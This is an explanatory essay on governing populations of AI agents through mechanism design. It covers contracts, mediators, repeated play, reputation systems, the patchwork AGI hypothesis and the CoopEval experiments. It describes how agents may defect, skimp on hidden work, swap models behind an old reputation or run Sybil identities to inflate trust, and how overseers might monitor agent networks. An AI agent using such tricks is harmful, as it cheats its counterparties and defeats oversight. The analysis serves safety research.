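# Governing populations of AI agents through institutions and mechanism design

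## Governing AI agents through the rules they act under

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, such as by searching for information, writing code, sending messages and spending money. An agent population consists of many AI agents, often with different owners and developers, that interact in a shared environment. One way to make a population safe is per-agent alignment, which means making each agent's goals and dispositions match what people want. Another is to govern the population through institutions, which are rules about who may do what, together with the means of monitoring and enforcing them. Examples include contracts, reputations, prices and fines. Much of the theory comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a desired outcome.

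*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a case in which robot A offers to pay robot B for the time and energy needed to do a task near B. Before answering, B buys advice from C, a program without a body that has more information about where the other robots are and can judge whether the price is fair or a better job is available.

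Agents already trade with one another on a small scale. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a December 2025 experiment, Claude agents haggled over employees' belongings. Each agent had $100 to spend, and together they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. NDTV, citing TechCrunch, reports that 69 employees took part and that Claude first interviewed each of them about what to sell, at what price, and how their agent should negotiate. This was an easy test because the agents traded goods rather than services, the owners were colleagues, and one developer had built all the agents.

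Suppose now that different companies own robots A and B, and that each robot is perfectly loyal to its owner. The errand is worth 10 to A's owner and costs B's owner 6, so any price between 6 and 10 leaves both better off. Neither robot knows the other's figure. They meet on a platform where both name a price at the same moment, and if A's offer is at least as high as B's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. If both are honest, the price is 8 and each owner gains 2. But if B asks for 9 while A is honest, the price rises to 9.50 and B's owner gains 3.50. A can do the same for its owner by offering 7 when B is honest. If both robots do this, A's offer is below B's asking price, so they don't trade and their owners miss out on a combined gain of 4.

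Neither robot has bad values or disobeys anyone. Making them more loyal would not help, since each shaded its figure out of loyalty. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes another case of this problem, in which two users' assistants try to book the same accommodation for the same date. However well each assistant understands its own user, that does not determine who should get the room. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that aligning agents in isolation does not guarantee that the population is aligned.

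### The elements of a mechanism

Mechanism design treats the lost errand as a fault in the platform's rule. The players are A and B. Their private information is A's 10 and B's 6, each known only to that robot. Their actions are the figures they may name, and their payoffs are what each side gains or loses under every combination of actions. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Honesty on both sides is not an equilibrium under the midpoint rule, because B gains an extra 1.50 by asking 9 instead of 6.

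A rule is incentive-compatible if each agent does best by being truthful or complying. The platform could get such a rule by posting a fixed price of 8 and letting each robot answer only yes or no. If the errand costs B 6, B gains 2 from a deal and nothing without one, so its best answer is yes whatever A does. If the errand costs B 9, B would lose 1 from a deal, so its best answer is no. A does best to say yes if the errand is worth more than 8 to it and no if it is worth less. Both robots now have reason to answer honestly, but some good trades are lost. For example, an errand worth 7 to A that costs B 6 does not happen at a price of 8. The platform cannot avoid this by choosing a better price, because it does not know A's value or B's cost.

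Compliance includes choosing to take part. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, ask whether a navigation app could move a population of drivers onto better routes while still giving each driver a reason to participate. An app that shortens the average journey by sending some drivers on longer routes will lose those drivers.

### The prisoner's dilemma and three levers

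The haggling robots' problem is closely related to a more general one, the social dilemma, in which each agent gains by defecting although all would be better off if all cooperated. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version used from here on, two agents each do a job for the other and choose whether to do it carefully (cooperate) or skimp (defect). Each agent starts with a payoff of 1. A careful job lowers the payoff of the agent that does it by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2. A skimped job changes neither payoff.

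| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 2 each | first 0, second 3 |
| First agent defects | first 3, second 0 | 1 each |

Defecting brings an agent 3 instead of 2 if the other agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other agent does, and two self-interested agents end up with 1 each when they could have had 2. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) distinguishes two motives for defecting, each worth 1 in this table: greed, the wish to exploit a partner who cooperates, and fear of a partner who does not.

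A designer who wants careful work has three levers: making an act impossible, making it costly, and changing what the agent wants.

Making skimping impossible leaves only the top left cell of the table. Designers can do this more often in software than in human society. Miller and Drexler (1988) point out in *Markets and Computation* that a computer system can establish rules as "genuine constraints", whereas a legal system can only penalise violations. A person can break into a locked office and be punished for it, but a program without the right access may have no way in.

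A fine for every defection makes skimping costly by changing the payoffs. Defecting against a cooperator then brings 3 minus the fine, compared with 2 for cooperating, and defecting against a defector brings 1 minus the fine, compared with 0 for cooperating. Any fine above 1 makes cooperation the dominant strategy, provided that someone catches every defection and that the agent minds losing the money.

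The remaining option is to change the agent's own goals. Suppose an agent values the other side's payoff at some fraction *w* of its own. Facing a cooperator, it gets 2 + 2*w* from cooperating and 3 from defecting. Facing a defector, it gets 3*w* from cooperating and 1 + *w* from defecting. In both cases, cooperating is better once *w* is above one half. This requires a broader kind of alignment than loyalty to the user, since an agent that cares only about its own user has a *w* of zero and defects. A considerate agent that meets an indifferent one gets 0 while the other gets 3, which gives owners a reason to prefer indifferent agents. A fine, by contrast, applies to every agent on the platform, whoever built it.

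The last two levers are harder to separate when agents learn, because an incentive can sometimes leave a habit that lasts after the incentive is removed. Baumann added a planning agent to games of this type, which watched the players' actions and gave extra rewards and punishments to raise the total payoff. The players learned to cooperate, whereas they had learned to defect without the planner. In some games cooperation persisted after Baumann switched the planner off, while in others it needed continuing intervention.

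### From computational markets to AI services

The proposal to run software by such rules predates language models by decades. Miller and Drexler wrote about programs spread over many computers and serving "different owners pursuing different goals". They proposed agoric systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, in which owners of processor time and storage charge the programs that use them, and programs charge one another for services. One of their examples is the round-robin scheduler, a common way to share a processor by giving every running process an equal turn. Two owners running one process each get half the machine each, but if one of them splits the same work into nine processes, that owner gets nine tenths. The processor becomes a commons that everyone has reason to overuse. If each turn has a price, the owner of the nine processes pays for nine turns.

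Miller and Drexler also wanted firm boundaries between programs. A program can access another only if its creator gave it that access, a program that already had access passed it on, or it created the other program itself. They compared these boundaries to property rights. Their design combines hard constraints on access with prices for everything the constraints permit.

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) approached the problem from robotics in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*. Stanford was planning a building with about a hundred mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. A single programmer could not foresee every encounter, and robots that negotiated at every corner would get little done. One alternative is to have all the robots keep to the right, as cars do.

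A social law of this kind takes away some of each programmer's freedom and in return guarantees something about how the other robots behave. Some laws take away more freedom than others. Shoham and Tennenholtz's first traffic law sends all robots round a grid along one fixed snaking route. No two robots collide, but on a 100 by 100 grid a robot may need 9,999 steps to reach the point just behind it. Their second law assumes robots can sense their immediate neighbours. It lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the first, gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrives first, and allows routes close to the shortest. Shoham and Tennenholtz also proved that finding a useful law automatically is, in general, NP-complete, which means no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

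They state that the guarantee holds provided that all programmers abide by the law. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that obeying some laws may be irrational if each agent has a different designer, and that the theory had neglected whether its laws would be stable. The design of social laws therefore raises the problem of incentive compatibility. A law to keep right is easy to sustain, because a robot that drives on the left when all others keep right only causes its own collisions. A law that requires careful work in the prisoner's dilemma is harder to sustain, because each agent does better by breaking it, whatever the others do.

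Research on electronic institutions responded to the same worry with enforcement. The economist Douglass North had described institutions as the rules of the game in a society. *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012) applies this idea to software, with a Spanish fish market as its main example. Fish delivery, buyer registration, the auction and payment are each a "scene" with its own roles and protocol for who may say what. The designers don't control the agents' internal decisions.

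Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, had already built software to run such institutions. They assumed that some participants would deviate or cheat, so their agents never interact directly. Every message passes through the AMELI system, which checks it against the protocol for the current stage and blocks it if it does not fit. In a double auction, for instance, the designer can restrict buyers to accepting the lowest offer. This makes some violations impossible, such as bidding out of turn, but the filter cannot verify that a box sold as fresh hake contains fresh hake, or control agents that communicate through another channel.

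Three decades after the agoric papers, Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, applied a related picture to the future of AI as a whole. His model, Comprehensive AI Services, starts from the tasks that AI systems perform for someone, whereas writers on superintelligence had mostly imagined one rational agent with a goal of its own. Drexler expects AI systems to automate the tasks of research and development too. In this model, agents are "a class of service-providing products" (Drexler, quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*). In Drexler's slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), the comprehensive range of services provides the "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform any task that people can routinely perform.

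### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, draws a safety argument from this line of thought. It proposes the patchwork AGI hypothesis, which holds that general capability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. The agents have complementary skills and tools, and they pass each piece of work to whichever can do it best. Most current alignment methods assume a single system that one developer can test and correct before release. No single developer could do this for a patchwork that grew out of many companies' agents, and perhaps nobody would notice when it arrived.

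Their example is a financial analysis report that a group of agents can produce together but no member could produce alone. An orchestrating agent sends one agent to search for market news and company filings. Another, which specialises in parsing documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. A third, which can run code, looks for trends in those figures, and the orchestrator writes the summary.

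The example shows well enough how agents can pool skills, but it is a weak illustration of the danger because one company could own all four agents. Lee and colleagues would not count such a team as a society of agents, since its members have no objectives apart from the common task and its owner could test the whole team like any other product. Tomašev and colleagues grant that developers who build a modular AGI on purpose can add safeguards as they go. They are concerned about unplanned networks, in which agents discover one another through shared communication standards and buy the skills they lack. The example would show the danger better if each agent had a different owner, because the document parser would then gain by skimping on its work, as in the table above, and the orchestrator might not be able to tell.

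The main argument for expecting general capability to arise in this way is economic. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough, and specialised agents multiply to serve particular needs. The network of agents stays sparse if connecting them is expensive, but if common standards bring that cost close to zero, the network could grow faster than the safety measures around it.

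A second argument, based on the patchy abilities of individual models, has weakened quickly. *Distributional AGI Safety* cites time horizons below three hours for most models. A time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR, which measures these horizons, put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The more a single agent can do, the less it needs a patchwork of agents to fill its gaps. The argument from cost still holds, and so does the case for governing agent populations, because a market among capable agents can be flawed wherever general intelligence appears first.

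Recognising a patchwork AGI would be harder than testing one model. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough subjects to count as general. An overseer would track the hardest tasks that the best coalitions complete and how often new collaborations bring new abilities. It would also map which agents talk to which, and look for stable, dense clusters that might be lasting "intelligence cores". If capability builds up gradually, there may be a trend to watch but no threshold. All these measurements require a view of the whole network, and when the agents have many owners, perhaps no single party has one.

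They propose four layers of defence for such networks. The primary layer is the design of sandbox economies, linked digital markets in which AI agents transact more or less apart from the human economy. They suggest that a population of agents could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators would deal with visible transactions instead of opaque reasoning. In the two-agent game, a fine above 1 led an agent that cared only about its owner to work carefully. How far can rules replace the alignment of individual agents when there are thousands of agents, when some harmful acts are ones the rule-writers did not foresee, and when the detectors and judges may also be AI systems?

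## Contracts, mediators and repeated dealings

A fine works only if some authority can impose it on both agents, and agents with different owners may not be under the same authority. They can still cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if they can sign a contract with each other, hand their decisions to a mediator, or expect to meet again. None of these arrangements requires an agent to care about anyone but its owner.

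### Contracts

Suppose the two agents sign a contract under which an agent that defects pays 1.5 to a partner that cooperates. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 2 each | 1.5 each |
| First agent defects | 1.5 each | 1 each |

Cooperating now earns an agent 2 instead of 1.5 if its partner cooperates, and 1.5 instead of 1 if its partner defects, so it is the better choice either way. Any payment above 1 has this effect, the same threshold as for the fine. Unlike a fine, the payment stays between the two agents, and nobody has to force them to sign, since each gets 2 with the contract and 1 without it.

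Before anyone tried such contracts on language models, researchers tested similar incentives on simple learning agents. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) tested a planning agent like the one described earlier. In a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs, the probability that both players cooperated at the end of training was 0.004% without the planner and 98.7% with it. It fell back to 0.48% after the researchers switched the planner off and let the players keep learning. With a planner that could only move payoffs from one player to the other, as a contract does, the probability was 91.4%.

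Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, replaced the planner with an agreement between the players, and the contract above is one of their examples. They explain why two looser arrangements fall short. Voluntary gifts don't change the equilibrium, because an agent that has already received careful work has no reason to pay for it. A binding promise to take a particular action fails when the action helps only the other side, because a selfish agent would commit to cleaning a shared river only if it were paid.

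They also prove that if one agent may propose any contract, every other agent can veto it, and all the agents can observe everything that happens, then every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total payoff. (An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if it would still be an equilibrium from any point the game could reach, which rules out empty threats.) The drawback is that the proposer takes the whole gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer could add a signing fee of 1 to the contract. The other agent would then get 2 minus 1, the same as if it refused, while the proposer would get 3. The result also does not hold if two or more agents may make proposals.

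In experiments by Christoffersen and colleagues, agents learned several games by trial and error. In the river game, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody clears waste from a river, but clearing it earns no reward. A contract in this game gives an agent a fixed reward for each piece of waste it clears, taken from the other agents' rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, groups of two, four and eight agents with contracts all reached the highest possible total reward. In the river game, standard training with contracts fell short for the larger groups, perhaps because the agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to act under them. Performance recovered when the researchers first drew contracts at random and let the agents practise under each. The researchers designed every type of contract by hand, leaving the agents one number to choose, and agents could not breach a contract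 because it altered their rewards directly.

### Repeated dealings

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate without an outside enforcer. The simplest strategy is grim trigger, in which an agent cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever.

Let *d* be the chance that another round follows the current one, so that the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − *d*). Against a partner that plays the grim trigger, an agent that always cooperates can expect 2/(1 − *d*) in total. An agent that defects from the start gets 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*) in total. Cooperation is at least as good when

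2 ≥ 3(1 − *d*) + *d*,

which means when *d* is at least one half. If the chance of another round is 0.8, the agents can expect five rounds, and cooperating brings 10 against 7 for defecting. If the chance is 0.4, cooperating brings 3.33 against 3.67, and the partnership collapses.

The agents must not know which round is the last. If they did, both would defect in it, since neither could retaliate afterwards. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

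Whether cooperation is worthwhile also depends on what the partner does. Cooperating with a partner that always defects is a loss, so mutual defection from the start remains an equilibrium however long the relationship lasts. Under permanent retaliation, a single careless job can end a partnership that both sides wanted to keep.

### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan that all the agents know in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the useful plan is to cooperate if both agents delegate and to defect if only one delegates. Each agent can now cooperate, defect or delegate, and the table gives that agent's payoff.

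| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates on its own | Partner defects on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate on its own | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect on its own | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the partner delegates too. The mediator must cooperate only when both players delegate. If it also cooperated for a lone delegator, the partner could defect without delegating and get a payoff of 3.

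A mediator needs no payments, which helps when agents have nothing to pay with. But the agents must give it control of their actions and trust it to follow its published plan. The navigation app mentioned earlier would be a mediator for any drivers who let it choose their routes.

### CoopEval

In *CoopEval*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made what they believe is the first comparison of these mechanisms on the same agents and games. The six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before it answers and one that does not. They instructed each agent to maximise its own points.

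The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as here. In the public goods game, each of three players can keep 1 point or put it into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. A contributor gets back only half of what it puts in, although all three do better if all contribute. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers in a price war each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both sellers receive that number. Otherwise, the seller with the lower number receives that number plus 2 and the other receives the lower number minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other until both are at 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money while the recipient decides whether to share the returns.

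Tewolde and colleagues left out the names of the games and gave the actions neutral labels to keep the models from recalling a textbook answer. The games were still easy to recognise, and in one reasoning sample they print, Gemini identifies the prisoner's dilemma immediately.

Every combination of models played every game three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. Under repetition, the models were told there was an 80% chance of another round, and they could see the last three rounds. Under contracts and mediation, each agent proposed a design, and all of them voted to choose one. A contract took effect only if every agent then signed it. In two reputation variants, agents met new partners each round. In one variant they saw the partner's own recent record, and in the other they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.

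In theory, all these mechanisms can sustain cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, contracts or mediation can achieve that outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The same holds for repetition and the fuller reputation variant if another round is likely enough. For the simpler reputation variant, they prove a weaker result, in which the equilibrium may rely on empty threats. All the proofs work like the grim trigger. Everyone follows the better plan until someone departs from it, and then everyone returns to the original equilibrium.

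The scores below run from 0, the payoff when all defect, to 1, the payoff when all cooperate. The averages are as published, and the single-game scores are rescaled here from the published payoffs. The last column gives the average after simulated selection, which is explained later.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
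| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Reputation, own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | n/a |
| Reputation, with partners' records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | n/a |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game.

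Contracts have the highest average score, but most of their lead comes from the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts and mediation score about the same, and in the trust game repetition scores highest. Most of the models designed poor contracts for the trust game. The recipient can gain 10 points by keeping everything, so a contract has to transfer more than 10 points to deter this, compared with just over 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Claude's proposals made sharing stable 83% of the time, while the other models' proposals did so only 50% to 67% of the time.

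The average also doesn't show which models gained. The version of Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138 under contracts, which is above the score for full cooperation, because contracts can move points from one player to another. Claude scored 0.557. In the public goods game, it ended up with 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed, although its result varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

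### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

The theorem shows only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. In each of these games, it is also an equilibrium for everyone to defect and refuse every contract, since signing achieves nothing if the other side won't sign. The mechanisms differ in how much each agent must assume about the others to reach the cooperative equilibrium. Once the 1.5 contract is in force, an agent needs to assume nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, delegating to a good mediator can't leave an agent worse off. Under repetition, cooperating benefits an agent only if its partner will reciprocate, and under reputation, only if strangers will read its record and act on it. The average scores fall in the same order, from contracts to mediators to repetition to reputation.

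In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests a related explanation he calls strategic legibility, meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use that to make a good decision. A contract states the new incentives in numbers, whereas under a reputation system the agent has to interpret a history.

The reputation results fit this idea. Under reputation, uncertainty about the other players' intentions came up in 58% of the models' reasoning, far more than under any other mechanism. The reputation variant with more information did worse than the one with less. The models also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. In the prisoner's dilemma, when agents saw only the partner's own record, raising the chance of another round from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered the average payoff from 1.54 to 1.32,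 although a good reputation should matter more when more rounds are likely. Under repetition, the same change made little difference, as theory predicts, since all the probabilities tested were above one half.

Results from the stag hunt fit the legibility explanation less well. In this fifth game, used as a check, cooperating is already the best reply to a partner that cooperates. The ranking of mechanisms reversed, with the simpler reputation variant averaging 4.96 points out of 5 and contracts averaging 4.33, the lowest of any mechanism. GPT-4o and Qwen did hardly better with contracts than with no mechanism. If legibility is the explanation, contracts can make an easy problem harder, and legibility must depend on the game and the model as well as the mechanism.

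The experiment also gave contracts and mediation an advantage by letting agents vote on proposals, so one agent proposing a good design was often enough for the whole group. Under repetition and reputation, every agent had to work out a strategy alone. Tewolde acknowledges that the voting may explain part of the success of contracts and mediation, and that the reputation games gave agents no way to agree on how to interpret a record. A fairer comparison would let agents under repetition and reputation propose a shared strategy and vote on it too. Without that test, the low reputation scores are stronger evidence about the two versions tested than about reputation in general.

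The gap between mediation and contracts arose because the players nearly always signed the winning contract, whereas GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes concluded that delegating was its best option but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

### Selection among the models

The averages in the table assume that all six models are equally common. In a real market, users would switch to the models that earned more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this for 1,000 steps using replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory. Each model starts with a sixth of the population. At each step, the models that earn more on average against the current mix gain share from the rest. With the settings used, if one model earns a point more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 10% per step.

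With no mechanism, selection lowers the average from 0.072 to 0.021, and GPT-4o loses out because it sometimes cooperates. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that cooperate reliably with one another take over, and the average rises to nearly 1. Tewolde and colleagues could not do the calculation for reputation, because agents there keep changing partners, so pairings of models have no fixed payoff.

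This is good evidence that the mechanisms reverse the direction of selection, perhaps the most encouraging result in the paper. Competition would drive out cooperators on a platform that relied on models that were already inclined to cooperate, but would increase their number on a platform with working contracts.

But no model learned anything during those 1,000 steps. The payoffs came from matches the models had already played, and only the models' shares of the population changed. The result therefore applies to customers choosing among six existing products. The simulation does not include new models. A developer might train one to earn as much as possible under contracts, and it might find a weakness that none of the six looked for. Tewolde describes tests against deceptive and more strongly optimised agents as work in progress.

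A platform open to everyone also cannot wait for weak models to disappear, because new ones keep arriving. The scores before selection are probably a better guide for such a platform, and they show that models miss a fifth of the possible gain even under contracts.

### Contracts in a richer game

Each of CoopEval's games fits in a small table that the players can read in full. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests contracts in a game that takes more planning. Two agents cross a board of 16 coloured tiles, and each step uses up a chip of the tile's colour. One agent starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has two green chips for the neutral green tiles. An agent that reaches the far corner gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left.

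The agents can promise to pay for each other's steps, but nothing enforces these promises. Across six models, agents broke an average of 32% of them when payment was due. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%.

Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a judge model turns the agreement into structured data that lists who pays for which tile. The game makes each payment automatically, and an agent that can't pay scores zero. These contracts raised the joint reward from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum. In another version, the agreement stays in ordinary language, and the judge rereads the whole negotiation at every turn to decide whether the contract covers the move.

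The ordinary-language contracts did harm on boards where neither agent could finish without the other. Both agents finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the structured version and only 46% with the ordinary-language version. Both kinds of contract covered the same amount, about 2.6 tiles per game, but the agents needed four between them, so they had to make further deals. They proposed 3.0 further deals per game with structured contracts and only 1.4 with ordinary-language ones. When they turned down a deal, they very often gave the contract as their reason, as if it had already settled everything.

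The gains were also uneven. On boards where only one agent needed help, structured contracts raised that agent's reward by 68% but did not significantly benefit the stronger agent. A self-interested agent in the stronger position would have little reason to sign. Christoffersen and colleagues' proposer would have demanded something in return for its help, but these models tended to split the tiles evenly. When Wyse and colleagues let agents trade points instead of tiles, the outcome reversed, and in 39% of the contracts on these boards only one side was due to receive anything. Each model played only against a copy of itself, in most cases once per board, so these figures are less reliable than CoopEval's and don't show how contracts between different models would work.

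### The cost of enforcement

In CoopEval, a signed contract never fails and costs nothing to enforce, because the program adds the payment to the score. Suppose instead that the payment of 1.5 goes through only with probability *q*. The expected payment is then 1.5*q*, which must be above 1 for cooperation to remain the better choice, so *q* must be above two thirds. A payment of 5 would work with any *q* above one fifth, but only for agents that can afford to lose 5 on a job worth 2 to the partner. The contract raises each agent's payoff by 1, so it is not worth signing if enforcement costs each side more than that. Many dealings between AI agents will be very small, and a dispute over a single skimped job could easily cost more than the job.

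The program also sees every action, but an agent that buys a document summary may be unable to tell careful work from skimped work, and then it cannot show that the seller owes it anything. Any real contract between agents raises the question of who could settle such a dispute, and with what power. If such contracts work, sellers could also use them to keep prices high at their customers' expense.

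Tewolde proposes that designers publish a mechanism card for each such system, modelled on AI companies' model cards. The card would list the infrastructure the mechanism needs, its formal guarantees, the exact version tested, its performance and any safety failures found. The infrastructure requirements for CoopEval's contracts would be demanding, because the platform must observe every action correctly and be able to move payments between agents without their further consent.

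## Identity and reputation

Contracts and repeated dealings both depend on an agent being able to recognise the other party when it returns. If an agent can cheat, drop its name and come back under a new one, nobody can punish it with a grim trigger or collect what it owes under a contract. One owner can also run several accounts that pose as independent agents, which researchers call a Sybil attack.

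Suppose a stranger's agent offers to extract figures from company filings. A buyer deciding whether to trust it relies on a chain of five links. A persistent identifier, such as an account name or a cryptographic key, shows that this is the same agent that offered the service last week. Verification connects the identifier to an owner, whom a platform or a court can hold responsible. A transaction record lists the jobs done under the identifier and how they turned out. A scoring rule turns the record into a number. The buyer then uses that number to decide on access, such as whether to hire the agent and how much to pay before seeing the work.

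AI agents strain reputation systems in ways that human traders do not. A person's character and skill change slowly, but an operator can replace the model behind an identifier overnight and keep its score. Suppose buyers see the average of all past ratings, and an agent running an expensive, careful model has earned 100 ratings of 100. If its owner then switches to a cheap model that earns 0 every time, the average stays above 90 for the next 11 jobs.

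Operators can also copy agents. Tomašev and colleagues count this among the advantages of AI collectives, because copies of one base model may be less misaligned with one another. But copying causes problems for reputation systems, because a thousand copies can pose as unrelated agents or all work at once under one agent's good reputation.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should bind together its operator, service address, model or software version, wallet spending limits, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour, not just a name or wallet address. Recording the version would reveal when an operator switches to a cheaper model. The platform would still have to decide how much of the old version's reputation score the new one inherits. If it inherits nothing, honest owners lose their reputation with every upgrade. A full transfer would let a worse model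 keep the old score, with only the version number to warn users.

### What a good name is worth

Suppose a trusted agent earns 2 more per deal than one that nobody trusts, and after each deal there is a 0.9 chance of another. The agent's good name is then worth

2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.9³ + … = 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18.

If buyers abandon an agent after one bad job, it has no reason to cheat for a gain of less than 18.

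This assumes that the agent can't come back under a new identity. If a new identity costs 5 and buyers trust newcomers at once, the cheater can buy one and carry on as before, so the punishment is only 5.

Buyers can raise the punishment for cheating by putting newcomers on probation. If a new identity earns no premium on its first five deals, the cheater also loses 2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁵), or about 7.4, for a total punishment of about 12.4. If probation lasts at least 13 deals, a new identity costs more than it is worth, and the punishment is the full 18.

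Honest newcomers have to go through the same probation. If buyers trusted a newcomer from its first deal, it could expect premiums worth 20 over its lifetime. With the fee and the five-deal probation, it can expect 6.8. An agent with a 50% chance of each further deal expects two deals in total, worth 4. That is less than the fee, so it would stay out even without the probation.

The calculation also assumes that an agent cheats one buyer at a time and that the next buyer hears about it before dealing with the agent. If ten copies work under one name and all cheat at the same moment, gaining 3 each, their owner gains 30 and loses 18. To prevent this, a platform would have to limit how much business one name can have open at once.

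Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much distrust of newcomers lowers a whole population's payoffs. In their model, players meet at random each round and play the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, with 1 subtracted from every payoff. Everyone can see the full history of every name. After each round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players. If that share is 10%, a player stays for ten rounds on average, which matches the 0.9 chance of a further deal.

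When players cannot change their names, a mild rule sustains full cooperation: each player defects against anyone who broke the rule in the previous round and cooperates with everyone else. When players can change names freely, this rule fails because a cheater can return as a newcomer. In theory, the whole population could still sustain cooperation with a grim trigger, under which everyone stops cooperating permanently after any defection, but a single mistake or one player who enjoys causing trouble would end cooperation for everyone.

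A sturdier convention imposes dues on newcomers. When a newcomer meets a veteran, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects. With 10% turnover, veterans need to do this in only about 58% of rounds to make starting over under a new name unattractive, and the population loses about 5% of the gain from full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better. Veterans must be better off than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again. The least wasteful way to make them better off is to let them take from newcomers. A probation that lowers newcomers' earnings without raising anyone else's is less efficient.

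The 5% loss depends on turnover, and rises to 14% if a quarter of the players leave each round. Many AI agents may last for only one task, so attaching reputations to agents could cause large losses for the population. Owners last longer than their agents, which is a reason to attach reputations to owners instead.

### Scores that false identities cannot raise

An owner with many accounts can also use them to review one another. Some scoring rules are symmetric, meaning that scores depend only on the pattern of who reviewed whom, not on the names involved. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that no symmetric rule can be proof against Sybil attacks. An attacker could copy the entire network using false identities that review each other exactly as the real agents do. Because the rule ignores names, it must give the copy of the best-scoring agent the same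 score as the original.

Some asymmetric rules do better because they start from an agent the user already trusts. Suppose a buyer trusts agent B up to 10, based on work B has done for it. The buyer scores any other agent by how much trust could flow to it along a chain of agents that vouch for one another, with a limit on how much each link can carry. If B creates 100 false identities and vouches for each of them up to 1,000, none of them scores above 10, because the buyer's trust can reach them only through its link to B.

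That leaves a gap because each of the 100 identities scores 10, so a buyer that treats them as separate agents could risk 1,000 in total on B's fakes. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, criticise earlier definitions for this reason. They consider the ratio of the identities' total gain to the attacker's real contribution, and call an attack strongly beneficial if adding identities can raise that ratio without limit. The flow rule fails their test, although it passes Cheng and Friedman's.

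*AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments between AI agents, applies the limit to the whole region of the network behind B. B cannot increase the total amount that honest agents extend to that region by creating more identities there or having them vouch for each other. Such a limit would also limit the damage from the ten copies that cheat at once.

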